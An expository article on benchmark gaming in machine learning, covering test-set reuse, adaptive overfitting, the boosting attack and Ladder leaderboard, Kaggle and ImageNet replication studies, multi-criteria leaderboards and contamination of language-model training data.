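# Benchmark gaming and the case for iterative, adversarial evaluation of AI systems

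## Benchmarks, test sets and what a held-out score can show

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed task, a set of test items with known answers, and a scoring rule. Researchers run different systems on the same items and compare the results, often on a public ranking called a leaderboard. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

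People use the score on those 14,042 questions as evidence of a wider ability, but the score can rise when the ability does not. Benchmark gaming means any practice, intended or not, that raises a benchmark score more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some of it is cheating, but much of it is ordinary, well-meant engineering. To see how such engineering can inflate a score, we first need to know why people trust the score.

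Benchmark scores influence research funding, sales and regulation. Speech-recognition benchmarks from the US defence research agency DARPA affected funding, though two accounts describe nearly opposite effects. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 benchmark showed that the leading AI methods failed to beat simple statistics, and the result helped to reduce research funding. In the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) write that funding was already scarce and that DARPA's shared speech tests brought it back, because sponsors could now track progress on a chart. Companies use scores to sell models, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark,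 ARC-AGI. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", as quoted from *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, says that such benchmarks should be strong predictors of what a model can do and of the risks it brings.

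### The static split

The builders of most benchmarks gather a large collection of examples, each an input paired with its right answer, and divide it into a training set and a test set (also called the holdout). Developers may use the training set however they like, but they must keep the test set out of training and use it to score the finished system. If the builders make this division once and everyone reuses it, it is called a static split. One example is MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits that researchers still use. Its usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

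Evaluators test a system on items held back from training because it can do well on the training items just by storing them. A lookup table that pairs every training image with its label makes no errors on those images but does no better than guessing on new ones.

The first split into training and test data may have come out of a dispute over results. According to Hardt and Recht, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, scanned letters and digits from 50 writers around 1959, tried a recognition method of Woody Bledsoe's, and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, with an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at another company, later used the same split and got 41.7%. Both men tested on the same 10 unseen writers,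 so their error rates can be compared, which is the main function of a benchmark.

### From a test score to a population score

Ten writers are of little interest to anyone who wants a machine to read everybody's handwriting. What such a person wants is the population score: the score a system would get on unlimited fresh items from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the standard definitions in terms of loss, which here is simply the error rate. Call the source $D$, a probability distribution over inputs $x$ and right answers $y$, and call the system $f$. The population loss is the chance that $f$ gets a fresh item wrong:

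$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can compute this, since it would take an endless supply of items. What a developer can compute is the empirical loss, the share of wrong answers on a test set $S$ of $n$ items:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Subtracting either loss from 1 gives the matching score.

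Suppose that the test items are independent draws from $D$, and that the developer settled on $f$ without using them. Then each item is like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $L_D(f)$. The share of wrong answers will on average equal that probability, so the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. How far off it is likely to be on a single test set follows from an inequality that Hoeffding (1963) proved in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes, for any margin $\epsilon$,

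$$\Pr\big[\,|L_S(f) - L_D(f)| \geq \epsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For a test of 1,000 items and a 5% risk of a larger error, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2000} \approx 0.043$, or ±4.3 percentage points. A system that scores 80% therefore has, with 95% confidence, a population score between 75.7% and 84.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The bound is conservative because it holds for any system at any level of difficulty. For 10,000 items it gives a margin of about 1.4 points, while the exact method that Recht and colleagues use gives at most 1 point.

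The more systems a leaderboard ranks, the more likely it is that at least one of them got lucky. The correction is easy if the developers fixed every system in advance. The chance that at least one of $k$ estimates misses by $\epsilon$ is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most $2ke^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 1,000 systems and 1,000 items, the margin that covers all the systems at once is $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/2000} \approx 0.073$, or 7.3 points. With a million systems it would be only about 9.4 points. The margin depends on the number of systems only through its logarithm, so a single test set can, in principle, serve a very large number of them.

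### Two assumptions

All of this arithmetic assumes that the system was chosen without using the test items. A developer can violate that assumption without training on any of them. If the developer tries a hundred variants, scores each on the test set and keeps the best, the choice depends on those particular items. Hardt and Recht put the number of evaluations on popular test sets in the tens of thousands, and many of the people running them had seen earlier scores. Neither the coin-toss argument nor the logarithmic bound applies to a system chosen by its test scores.

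The other assumption is that the test items resemble the tasks that matter. Hoeffding's bound covers only fresh items from the same source $D$, however many items are tested. A system can have a genuinely high population score on multiple-choice chemistry questions and be little use in a laboratory. This is specialisation, meaning skill that does not extend beyond a benchmark's own items, format or source.

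The US standards agency NIST has recently tried to get evaluators to say which quantity they are reporting. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is the same as the population score, and its margin of error is wider because it must account for chance in which questions the benchmark's builders included. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who mistook benchmark accuracy for generalized accuracy would conclude that one model was better when the data do not support that. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and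 it does not show whether such questions measure anything worth knowing. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged very few of them rigorous.

### Taking apart the gap between an old test and a new one

A direct way to check an old score is to write a new test. The researchers collect a second test set $S'$ from a source $D'$ that copies the original source as closely as they can manage, run the existing systems on it, and see how far the scores fall. Recht and colleagues did this for two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To interpret the falls they split the difference between the two losses into three parts:

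$$L_S - L_{S'} = G_{\text{adapt}} + G_{\text{dist}} + G_{\text{samp}}$$

The adaptivity gap, $G_{\text{adapt}}$, is $L_S$ minus $L_D$. The distribution gap, $G_{\text{dist}}$, is $L_D$ minus $L_{D'}$, and the sampling gap, $G_{\text{samp}}$, is $L_{D'}$ minus $L_{S'}$. (The original paper's name for the sampling gap is "generalization gap".) The equation is true by construction, since $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ cancel, but it is useful because it separates three explanations for a fall in scores. The adaptivity gap is how much the old test understates the system's errors on its own source. It grows when developers tune their systems to the old test items, though it also includes chance variation from drawing the original sample. The distribution gap is the systematic difference between the sources, for instance if the new images are a little harder. The sampling gap is chance variation from drawing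 the new sample.

Suppose a system gets 20% of the old items wrong and 30% of the new ones, so its score falls from 80% to 70%. Suppose we also knew that the true population losses were 22% for the old source and 29% for the new. The adaptivity gap is then 20 − 22 = −2 points, the distribution gap is 22 − 29 = −7, and the sampling gap is 29 − 30 = −1, which add up to −10. Only two of the ten lost points could reflect tuning to the old test. Most of the fall comes from harder items, and the old score was within two points of the system's true accuracy on the old source.

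In practice nobody can look up the 22 and the 29, but statistics can put a limit on the sampling gap. With 10,000 new items, chance accounts for at most about 1 point at 95% confidence, and 2 points at 99.99%. The other eight or nine points come from tuning and difficulty, and testing a single system can't show how much comes from each. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many systems from about a decade of research. The higher-scoring systems tended to fall less on the new test set, which points to the distribution gap. If tuning were the main cause, newer systems should have fallen furthest, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the original test set.

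### Language models and their training data

The static split between training and test data was designed for cases where everybody knew what the training set was. It does not suit language models well, the systems behind today's chatbots and most current benchmark contests, because of how developers build them.

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer collects a vast amount of text, much of it copied from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, a neural network computes the probability of every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable next time. Developers can use so much text because the next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The resulting model is good at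 continuing text but not especially good at doing what a user wants.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or by rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. Fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it can also drill a model in one type of exam question.

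An outsider comparing two language models usually does not know what text either was trained on. The training data may include published test questions, which is called contamination, and it may also include any amount of legitimate practice material. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay likens this to comparing two students when one has crammed for the exam. It proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

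### Goodhart's law, and gaming with and without intent

People who worry about benchmarks nearly always quote Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking. *Goodhart's law* (2018), by the economist Charles Goodhart, gives the history. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property bust could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is the anthropologist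 Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's worry about the money supply also applies to benchmark scores. A score may track ability well enough while nobody is trying hard to raise it, and stop doing so once companies compete on it. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to report success, and may overlook manipulation for that reason. A funder or laboratory that has staked its reputation on a benchmark is in much the same position. Still, the law is weak grounds for condemning any particular score. Goodhart calls it a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It also doesn't specify how fast a measure should decay, so the inflation in a given score has to be measured. Hardt, who accepts most of the case against benchmarks, also thinks that they have driven real progress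 for decades.

The pressure that Goodhart described can arise without cheating. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart on what happens when a researcher repeatedly refines a classifier using its results on the same test data. Duda and Hart called this "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until someone collects new samples. The researcher in their example changes a setting, reruns the test and keeps the change if the score went up, which looks like good practice. Some of the changes help in general, while others help only with those test items, and the researcher can't tell which from the test score.

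Someone who deliberately games a test can score well without any ability. Hardt and Recht give a recipe for a test in which every question has two possible answers. The contestant fills in a large number of answer sheets at random, without reading the questions, submits them all, and throws away every sheet that scores half or less. The final entry gives, for each question, the majority answer among the remaining sheets. Each of those sheets was slightly lucky on these particular questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages, so the entry will tend to score well above half. On fresh questions it would do no better than chance. Hardt and Recht offer the recipe as a worst case and say that researchers do not build systems this way. A rule against cheating would apply to this contestant but not to Duda and Hart's researcher, who has broken no rule and has no reason to suspect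 the score.

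## How repeated use of one test set inflates scores

A contestant can game a test without seeing the answers, because every score reveals a little about them. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key. The contestant submits a sheet of guesses, notes the score, then changes the first answer and resubmits. The score rises by one question if the new answer is right and falls by one if the old answer was right. Repeating this for every question gives the contestant a perfect score after 4,001 submissions, without learning anything about the subject.

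Duda and Hart's researcher, who keeps every change that raises the test score, gains information about the test items just as someone would by flipping answers one at a time, even though real AI systems aren't built by flipping answers. Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that arises when developers choose systems using earlier scores on the same test set, and hiding the items does not prevent it.

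Competition organisers ran into the problem early. Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions, publishes the test inputs without the answers, and contestants submit their predictions. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test set for the public leaderboard and keeps the other part private to decide the winner. It also limits how often a team may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) worked out how far a determined contestant could raise the public score despite these limits.

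### The boosting attack

Their attack is the recipe with the random answer sheets, in which a contestant submits many sheets, keeps those that beat chance, and takes a majority vote among them. It is named after boosting, a standard way of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. The gain depends on the number $n$ of hidden yes-or-no labels behind the leaderboard and the number $k$ of random sheets the contestant submits.

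With 4,000 labels, a random sheet gets 2,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 answers, or 0.79 percentage points. The contestant submits 400 sheets and keeps the roughly 200 that score at least 50%. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the kept sheets average about 50.63%.

An edge of 0.63 points barely helps one sheet, but a majority vote combines that edge across 200 sheets. Each surviving sheet is right on any given question with probability 0.5063, so the expected number of right votes is 101.3 out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The majority is right when there are more than 100 right votes, and 100 is 0.18 standard deviations below the mean. By the normal approximation, that happens about 57% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 57% on the leaderboard. On fresh questions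 it scores 50%, because each vote there is equally likely to be right or wrong.

The same calculation for any $k$ and $n$ gives

$$\text{leaderboard score} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and the second approximation holds while $k$ is small compared with $n$. Blum and Hardt prove the general form: with probability at least two thirds, the attack gains an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

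That growth is much faster than luck alone would produce. A contestant who submitted the same 400 random sheets and kept only the best would reach a little over 52%. For 400 systems fixed in advance, the union bound gives a margin of 3.5 points, and for 4,000 systems it gives 3.9. The attack gains 7 points with 400 submissions and about 21 with 4,000, because it uses the scores to build a new submission instead of just picking an old one.

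Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test set of 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used to calculate leaderboard scores. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The final submission did well on those labels but got only about half of the other 8,000 right. Rounding the published scores does little to stop the attack, because the proof still holds when each score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of leaderboard labels. Here that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle rounded much more finely, to the fifth decimal place. An organiser who rounded coarsely enough to hinder the attack would struggle to separate the leading teams.

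### Publishing fewer scores

The remedy that Blum and Hardt propose relies on a leaderboard's having a narrower job than scoring every submission. It has to show the best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder mechanism, changes the published result only when a submission clearly beats it. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, for instance one percentage point. For each submission the algorithm then:

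1. computes the submission's error rate on the test set;
2. checks whether this is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$;
3. if so, publishes the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$;
4. if not, publishes the old best again.

On this leaderboard, the contestant with the random sheets gets the same score almost every time, and so can no longer tell which sheets were slightly lucky.

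The guarantee concerns what they call the leaderboard error. Let $R_t$ be the published error rate after submission $t$, and let $L_D(f_i)$ be the population loss of system $f_i$, its error rate on unlimited fresh items. The leaderboard error is

$$\max_{t \le k}\;\Big|\min_{i \le t} L_D(f_i) - R_t\Big|$$

or the furthest the published best ever strays from the true best.

The proof bounds how much a contestant can learn from the feedback. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, and each update lowers it by at least about $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ updates, however many submissions arrive. A complete record of the feedback needs only the times of the updates and the new values, which fit in roughly $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\eta}$ bits. A record of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ forms, and the contestant's next submission depends only on this record, so at most about $2^B$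 systems could ever be tested. This number is large but fixed, so the union bound covers all those systems at once, as if the contestant had listed them before the competition.

The total error is then roughly the step size plus a statistical margin:

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\eta)}{\eta\, n}}$$

A large step makes the leaderboard coarse, while a small one lets out more information and widens the margin. The two terms balance when $\eta$ is about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and so the leaderboard error is at most of the order

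$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even when the developers fix their systems in advance.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful for a small competition. With 4,000 labels, 400 submissions and the best choice of step, the theorem gives a margin of about 21 points at 95% confidence, three times the inflation the attack achieves on an ordinary leaderboard. At that size the case for the Ladder rests on experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that adjusts the step automatically, requiring a submission to beat the old best by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two. They also adapted the attack to the new leaderboard, combining only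 the sheets that set a record. The published score then rose no higher than expected from the luckiest of $k$ random sheets. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker collects only about $\log k$ useful sheets.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" reran Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge, using 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The paper's leaderboard method, the Ladder, produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. Using the Ladder would have done this competition little harm, but it would also have brought little benefit, since little overfitting had occurred.

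Another algorithm, Thresholdout, lets a developer check many kinds of result against one holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues presented it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It compares each result on the training set with the same result on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes random noise, the algorithm returns the training figure, and the developer learns only that the figures roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. The number of permitted checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them find a difference above the threshold. In one simulation, the labels were random, so the true accuracy was 50%. A developer who used an ordinary holdout of 10,000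 examples both to select 500 variables and to test the resulting classifier measured an accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout's figure was within 4 points, its threshold, of the true accuracy.

### New images for old benchmarks

If developers of image classifiers had behaved like the attacker, a decade of work on the same test images should have badly inflated scores. Recht and colleagues tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran existing classifiers on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

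Every classifier lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both the old ImageNet images and the new ones. The model in first place dropped to third, and the one in fourth moved up to first.

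The models' new scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against their old ones. The slope is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test typically scored more than one point higher on the new test. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The best model's lead therefore grew from 10 points to 18, whereas increasing adaptive overfitting would have reduced it.

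However, a slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. When scores are close to 100%, real differences between systems show up as small differences in accuracy, and a harder test spreads them out again. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a system of skill $s$ correctly classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Suppose the new images are harder than the old by the same amount for every system. The early network's fall from 88.5% to 77.5% then determines that amount, and the model predicts that the best CIFAR-10 system will fall from 98.4% to 95.5%, which matches the actual result. So a difference in difficulty accounts for the steep slope without any growth in overfitting or special robustness in the newer system. The same calculation for ImageNet, starting from AlexNet, predicts 73.7% for the top system. It scored 72.2%, so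 there may be a small amount of adaptive overfitting, though nothing near 11 points.

Small choices in how people select images can move scores this much. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of candidates. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but they differed in how often paid workers had agreed that an image showed its supposed class. On the version with the images workers picked most often, the models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on an intermediate version and 11.8 points lower on the version chosen to match the original as closely as possible.

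This does not fully explain the fall. The third set was no harder than the original by the workers' rate of agreement (0.73 against 0.71), so this measure misses whatever made its images harder for the models. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have raised every model's old score by about the same amount. That would not change the models' order or the slope, and detecting it would require new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

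### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle's archive comes close to supplying such items. Most of its competitions split the test set at random into public and private parts, so one part is harder than the other only by chance. Contestants saw their scores on the public part throughout but on the private part only at the end. The difference between the two scores therefore measures adaptive overfitting directly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

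They found very little overfitting. The busiest competition scored by plain accuracy drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed almost perfectly. An attack with that many submissions could have gained about 8 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size (249,344 public items). Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would be expected to be worst, two of the four busiest competitions showed a systematic gap between public and private scores. The gap was only about 1 point, and in one of the two competitions the private scores were higher.

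In a finer statistical check, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a public-private gap as large as the real one for each submission. In most of the competitions they examined closely, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first attempt. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But with a couple of hundred thousand test items, even a trivial gap is statistically detectable, and many submissions were probably near-copies built with the same software, which distorts the calculation.

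Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had large average gaps, and each of the five had another problem. In one, the organisers had not split the items at random. Another had only 90 public items, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other two had private sets of only 209 and 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but note that a firm recommendation needs wider study.

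Reusing a test set may inflate scores less on Kaggle than on a research benchmark. Kaggle awards prizes based on a private score, so contestants who overfit to the public leaderboard mostly hurt their own chances, and it limits how often they may submit. A laboratory that publishes a score on a well-known benchmark usually faces no second, private test, and outsiders seldom know how many variants it tried first.

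### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new system scores well above the previous best, and ignore small changes, are applying the Ladder by hand. This would protect them from overfitting to the test set even if they didn't know about the Ladder.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models also limits this inflation. They took 66 ImageNet models and counted how often each pair was both right or both wrong on the same image. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their errors independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

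A test set can be reused on more models when the models make similar mistakes. Suppose a test set contains too few of the images that model A gets wrong, so A's score is too high. If model B fails on mostly the same images, its score will be too high for the same reason. The union bound treats these nearly identical events as separate chances of a misleading score, so it overstates the risk. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, models at the average accuracy of 75.6% and a tolerance of 1 point, the standard bound allows about 257,000 models to be tested. Accounting for the models' observed similarity allows about four times as many. If some images are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. Real models don't err independently on the hard images, which probably makes the true limit even higher.

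These figures apply to models that developers fixed before looking at the test set. For models chosen using earlier scores, Mania and colleagues prove a better bound than the usual one, but only if all the models the developers might have tried are similar enough, which is hard to check. The researchers could check the similarity of CIFAR-10 networks from an automatic search that used earlier results to choose which networks to try next. Random pairs agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% for equally accurate networks with independent errors. At the opposite extreme, two random answer sheets in the boosting attack agree on only half the questions.

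Recht and colleagues say that their data give little reason to prefer one explanation over the other, and both may be right. Having more classes probably also reduces overfitting. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no test but one time in a thousand on ImageNet, and Mania and colleagues cite evidence for this effect of class count on overfitting.

### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the similarity study, concludes from this history that benchmarks are more useful for ranking models than for scoring them. Quanta Magazine quotes him as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The ImageNet results show how benchmarks could mislead people and still help the field advance. The best model's 83% overstated its accuracy by 11 points as soon as the photographs changed slightly, so it was not a reliable measure of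 accuracy on photographs in general. But researchers were using the scores to decide which of two designs to build on, and the higher score nearly always identified the better one.

The position is persuasive for systems whose scores clearly differ, but less so for the top few places on a leaderboard, which attract the most attention. With 10,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of about 1 point, and less than half a point separated the ImageNet models that ranked first and fourth on the old test. Kaggle contestants call the reshuffling after private scores are released a "shake-up". Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study shake-ups because chance alone can reorder teams when many have nearly equal scores.

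A ranking of training methods also means more when everyone trains on the same data, as the ImageNet researchers mostly did. All of these studies date from 2019 or earlier, before models were trained on web-scale text. They show that repeated use of a test set did little harm to the evaluation of image classifiers and Kaggle entries, but this may not hold for language models, which learn from different data and compete on different kinds of leaderboard.

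### Many ways to be best

One of those differences is that language-model leaderboards usually list separate scores for mathematics, coding, reasoning and so on, and a reader who cares mostly about coding will rank the models differently from one who cares about mathematics. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the protection that the Ladder describes.

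The Ladder works because new best scores are rare, but they may not be rare when there are several criteria. For example, three systems submitted in turn might have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. Under equal weights, the second system beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5. For a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third system beats both. Each system is the best so far for some users, so each gives the leaderboard a reason to publish new information about the test set.

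Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of systems in which each new one is best, by a set margin, under some weighting of the criteria. With one criterion the capacity is small, since an error rate can fall by 5 points only about twenty times. With $d$ criteria that users may weight freely, the capacity grows exponentially in $d$. A number of criteria proportional to $\log k$ is therefore enough for each of $k$ successive submissions to be best by that margin, under some weighting, when it is introduced.

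This sets the size of test that an evaluator needs. Let $n_\star$ be the smallest number of test items with which some method can keep the published best accurate under every weighting, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, through $k$ submissions that may each depend on earlier feedback. Then

$$n_\star \propto \begin{cases} \log k & \text{for any fixed number of criteria,} \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \ge C\log k, \end{cases}$$

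where $C$ is a constant and the relation holds up to constant factors. If submissions rise from 1,000 to 100,000, $\log k$ grows by two thirds, while $\sqrt{k}$ grows tenfold. The higher rate is what it costs to answer $k$ arbitrary questions about a dataset when each question may depend on the earlier answers, so with enough criteria the advantage of tracking only the best system disappears. (This square root is a number of test items. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the boosting attack is the size of the error when a leaderboard publishes every score.)

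The same rate applies even if the leaderboard gives no scores and names only the approximate winner under each weighting. Letting users compare systems on only one criterion at a time, never on a mixture, does help, because reaching the $\sqrt{k}$ rate then takes a number of criteria proportional to $k$. But the leaderboard then provides no ranking for anyone who needs a system that is good at two things.

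Because the theorem leaves $C$ unspecified, it does not show whether five or ten criteria are enough to cause trouble in practice. Allouah and Duchi therefore attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, which tests models on five kinds of task; HELM Lite, which tests them on ten; LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly; and the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

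An adapted version of the boosting attack uses models that can already answer questions. The attacker picks two existing models with complementary strengths and creates thousands of "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send every question to one of the two models. After submitting the routers, the attacker keeps those with good published results and builds a final router that sends each question to the model most of them chose. The attack cost almost nothing to run, since the benchmarks' archives already record how each model did on each question. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks.

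Allouah and Duchi compared two leaderboards. One published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other published a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials. They called the final router a false winner if it ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

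| Benchmark | False winners, task scores published | False winners, overall records only | Score gap, task scores (points) | Score gap, overall records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

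The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published result and the best result on the held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile over the trials. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. Averaged over the four benchmarks, publishing task scores roughly doubled the gap and raised the rate of false winners from 49% to 95%.

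The single-number leaderboard also did poorly, with a false winner in nearly half of the trials. But it published every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a clear improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with overall records and to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduced it further, although a large enough margin also hides real progress. The routers were fairly similar to one another, because two of them can differ only on questions where the two underlying models score differently, but this similarity did not prevent false winners.

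Like the original boosting attack, this one shows what a developer could do. Ordinary developers do not submit tens of thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work on a model runs into the weakness. The old explanations may still apply. Far fewer models may become best under some weighting than the theory allows, either because real models are so similar or because developers make only limited use of the feedback. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task-by-task comparisons guided the design of later models and check whether the gains hold up on fresh questions.

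## Test questions in the training data

Someone attacking a leaderboard has to infer the answer key from scores, but a language model may have trained on the key itself. Most well-known benchmarks are on the public web, usually with their answers, so they can easily end up in training data. This contamination, whether by test items or close variants, lets a model answer from memory and can inflate its score even if nobody has run the test before.

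### How test items get into training data

Test questions mostly get into training data in ways that require no intent to cheat. In the simplest case, a program collecting web pages copies a page containing test questions, and nobody filters it out. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data is not enough. As Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forum discussions and other datasets. Some of these copies are paraphrases or translations. When a benchmark consists of public material, such as bug reports from open-source software, the answers were online before the benchmark existed.

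Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. A model that has memorised a test question can reproduce it, slightly changed, in a new training set. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) checked several public training sets against HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI. CodeAlpaca, which GPT-3.5 had generated, contained variants of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems, and samples of two large collections of web text and code contained variants of 8 to 18%, though none of this overlap need have been deliberate.

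Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so a few hundred test questions make up a larger share of them. The people who assemble these sets often want exam-style questions, and can include test questions by mistake or on purpose.

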